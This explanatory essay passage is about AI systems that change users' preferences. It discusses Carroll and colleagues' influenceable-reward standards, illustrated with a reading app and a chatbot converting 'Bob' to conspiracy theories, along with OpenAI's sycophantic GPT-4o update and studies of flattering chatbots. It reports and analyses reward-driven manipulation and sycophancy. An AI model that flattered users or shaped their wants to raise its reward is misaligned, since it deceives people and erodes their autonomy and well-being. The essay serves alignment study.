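If the app can always find good demanding articles, it does best by recommending them, whichever values we use to judge it. The choice of values matters when such articles are hard to find. If half of the demanding articles are worthless, recommending them is still best by Ruth's initial values, but recommending easy articles is best by the other two standards. In that case, an app that maximises her satisfaction as she goes along will spend the first month making her easier to please.

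Asking Ruth afterwards wouldn't reveal a problem. After two months of easy articles, she values them at 16 and would value the half-good demanding ones at only 3. If she had read the demanding ones instead, she would have been glad of that too, valuing them at 10 and the easy ones at 8. Her wants shift in favour of whatever she gets, which is the kind of change that prevents circles under von Weizsäcker's theorem.

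### Eight ways to keep score

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is an early general treatment of this problem. In the usual model of a machine's decisions, each action changes the state of the world, and a fixed function gives the reward. The paper adds the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can change θ as well as the world.

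In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Each round of conspiracy theories is worth −100 by his original values, and 100 by the values he holds once they have won him over. If the system scores every round by the values Bob has at the time, the first round scores −100 and each later one scores 100, so converting him gives a higher total than leaving him alone as soon as the system looks three rounds ahead. No policy is best by both sets of values, because the original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories and the converted Bob would want it always to.

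We can't tell from the numbers which Bob to listen to. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence looks welcome. A child may hate piano lessons at first and love them later, and many parents would continue the lessons. Elster had the same difficulty telling adaptation from learning.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for such a system and find a flaw in each:

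| Standard | Whose values judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at that step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | Hers at the end | Ignores everything she wanted earlier |
| Initial | Hers at the start | Locks in early wants, and may make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had at that step without the system | Doesn't help her values develop any better than they would have anyway, and may still distort them |
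| Constrained real-time | Hers at that step, but the system must leave their development unchanged | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Myopic | Hers now, ignoring all later steps | Can still influence her, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have, none of which may rate the system worse than doing nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

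A system that serves a person's initial values can still serve him badly, even though it gains nothing by pleasing a later self. If Charlie starts using a therapy chatbot while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought, the chatbot would go on encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Such a system may also change a person's values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. An assistant that serves his ambition will turn him into a poet and keep him at it, although by his new values every step is worth −10.

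The last standard in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It allows a policy that passes its test if no other passing policy is better by some values and worse by none. How well this protects Ruth depends on what she would do without the app. If she would read nothing, doing nothing scores 0, and both policies pass. The easy articles are worth 8 by her initial values and 16 by her changed ones, and the half-good demanding articles are worth 10 and 3. Neither policy scores higher by both sets of values, so the standard allows either. If Ruth would otherwise find demanding articles on her own, worth 9 over the two months by her initial values, the easy policy fails because it scores 8. The same test would stop Charlie's chatbot from challenging him if his present self would rather be left alone.

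Engineers could instead limit how far ahead the system plans. An app that looks only one month ahead compares 5 with 4 and recommends demanding articles. If it looks two months ahead, it gives up 1 unit in the first month to gain 3 in the second. Carroll and colleagues generalise this result for a simple case in which a person has one of two sets of values and cannot return to the first after changing. They prove that real-time scoring favours changing her if the system plans far enough ahead and can keep her more satisfied, on average, after the change than it ever could without it.

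But short-term planning also has dangers. A system that optimizes only for immediate clicks will use misleading headlines, even though they later reduce users' trust in the system. One that plans further ahead may avoid them.

### A chatbot that users liked

OpenAI ran into a related problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

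The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, each of which had looked good separately, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It added that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the effect.

OpenAI had some warning, because a few of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But its standard tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and nobody tested specifically for flattery before release. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

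The episode shows that a model can please people in the short run while serving them badly. It doesn't show that anybody's wants changed. OpenAI did not claim that they had, and three days of use could hardly establish it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier OpenAI statement, said the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That remedy should help if people tire of flattery, as they tire of misleading headlines. If they get used to it instead, training for long-term satisfaction could reward the model for changing them, as happens in Ruth's app.

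### Changed minds and changed wants

An assistant can change people's opinions without changing what they want. If a chatbot tells Ruth that a market would bring two hundred lorries a day and she stops supporting it, she may still care about quiet streets as much as before. To show that the chatbot changed what she wants, researchers would need evidence that she ranks the options differently while believing the same things about them.

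Much of the research deals with opinions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) describes a study by Rathje and colleagues in which ordinary chatbots had no effect on people's attitudes toward four divisive political issues, though more explicitly flattering or unflattering chatbots sometimes did. It also describes a study by Cheng and colleagues in which people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering chatbot were less willing to repair the relationship than people whose chatbot avoided flattery. That is a change in what people said they would do, and it may come from a changed opinion about who was at fault.

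Conlon and Schwardmann gave each of 1,500 people ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more flattering.

The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the opposite. The more flattering chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't leave them further apart than deciding alone did.

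This is probably because even a flattering chatbot tells people things they hadn't considered. The ordinary chatbot made participants slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. But when a task has no correct answer, such as giving money away, nobody can say whether participants learned something or came to want something else.

Three weeks of flattery from a chatbot may change preferences more than one conversation does. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. In the longest, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. People generally preferred to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with the flattering chatbot than among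 those with the neutral one.

This isn't clear evidence that people's wants changed, because each participant compared friends and family with the chatbot he or she had been using. The two groups were rating different products, and someone may like a flattering chatbot better without having changed at all. A more suggestive result is that people with the flattering chatbot were a little less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with other people. They may have begun to judge their friends by a higher standard, but the difference is small and came from an exploratory analysis.

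Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, come closest to measuring changed preferences. In two of their experiments, participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, then talked for five minutes to one or the other, assigned at random. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those assigned a chatbot said they would choose a chatbot in future, compared with 45.5 per cent of those assigned a person.

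About 68 per cent of the people assigned to a chatbot had chosen one beforehand, so their preference hardly moved. Among those assigned to a stranger, the share who chose a chatbot fell from about 62 per cent. The two questions were worded slightly differently, so the comparison is rough, but most of the gap between the groups seems to come from people who met a stranger and found him less judgmental than they had feared. Participants who talked to a chatbot also came to think better of its emotional support. Both groups may have corrected a belief, like the men in West Bengal who saw women lead.

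Shi and colleagues then worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned the type of topic. Before and after the study, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with AI, and whether they would choose to do so with a human. They could say yes to both.

| Assigned topics | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
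|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Not personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

In this study, the same people answered the same question twice, and their answers changed mainly among those who had talked about personal matters or chosen their own topics. This is good evidence that the conversations changed whom people say they would turn to. However, only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the final sample, no group went without a chatbot, and nobody checked whom participants confided in afterwards. Participants may also have simply learned that ChatGPT is better at such conversations than they had thought. Elster's test would be to take ChatGPT away for a few months and ask the question again.

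People may like some flattery from a chatbot without wanting ever more of it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the flattering one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, but the ordinary one was already flattering.

### Who should approve the change?

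The simplest protection is to ask Ruth at the start whether she would accept a month of easy articles that left her liking them more. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a person's reward function could also cover changes to that function, so Ruth could say what kind of reader she would like to become. Their own model doesn't directly allow this.

A company that only needs a user's permission to change her preferences can do so without a theory of autonomy. But her earlier self may refuse changes that she would later be glad of, as a farm labourer might refuse to try living in the city. Her earlier self is also just whoever she was when the company asked. If it asks Bob for permission after his conversion to conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them. To explain why it should have asked him sooner, the company needs some way to tell when Bob's judgment is reliable, which is close to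 the account of autonomy that Elster said he lacked.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that systems can't avoid shaping preferences and that designers should set rules for how systems do this. In the paper's untested sketch, the system tries to improve a person's estimated well-being within five limits. Kanwal and Tran also model beliefs separately from preferences, whereas Carroll and colleagues include both in θ.

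| Limit | What it requires | Would it stop the app from changing Ruth's tastes? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her urges, goals, identity and values don't conflict too much | Only while part of her still wants to read demanding articles |
| Reflective endorsement | She doesn't reject the outcome at the end | No |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences don't move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have been | Yes, if the limit is tight |
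| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind her preferences don't grow | Not if the easy articles are accurate |
| Empowerment | When it is unclear what she wants, she keeps her options open | Partly, since demanding articles must stay within reach |

The first two limits clearly need an account of autonomous change. A thorough adaptation removes inner conflict and produces sincere approval, so Elster's fox satisfies both limits. To exclude him, we would have to say which kinds of harmony and approval count.

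Bounded influence doesn't need such an account, because it measures how much a person changes, not whether the change is good. The changes in Ruth's two values add up to a distance of 7 + 4 = 11. But a good teacher changes people too. Kanwal and Tran add up the distance over time, so even a lasting change of 1 point would use up a budget of 12 within a year if they measured it monthly. They suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. That is sensible, but someone must first decide that a tutor's influence is acceptable.

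Applying a standard of epistemic integrity requires reliable facts but no theory of autonomy. The standard might have protected Bob, and it would forbid a chatbot to call a hopeless business plan brilliant. But it does not protect someone whose tastes change while her beliefs remain true.

Empowerment resembles Elster's practical test of whether a person is free both to do something and not to do it. Like that test, it rules out only one bad cause of Ruth's new taste. It also requires that she be able to go back to reading demanding articles, and a link on the screen may not be enough if she can no longer concentrate.

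Kanwal and Tran admit that other limits are possible and that choosing limits involves value judgments. They also accept that comparing a person with how she would have developed without the system is a poor guide when her existing path involves addiction or violence.

If the app's owner defends two months of easy articles by saying that Ruth likes them, he may be arguing in a circle, like the farmer who shut out the fox, because the app may have given her that taste. He could test whether his app produces such tastes by randomly assigning consenting new users, half to demanding articles and half to easy ones, and comparing what they want a month later. He would still have to decide what to recommend to Ruth tomorrow, when she sincerely asks for something easy.
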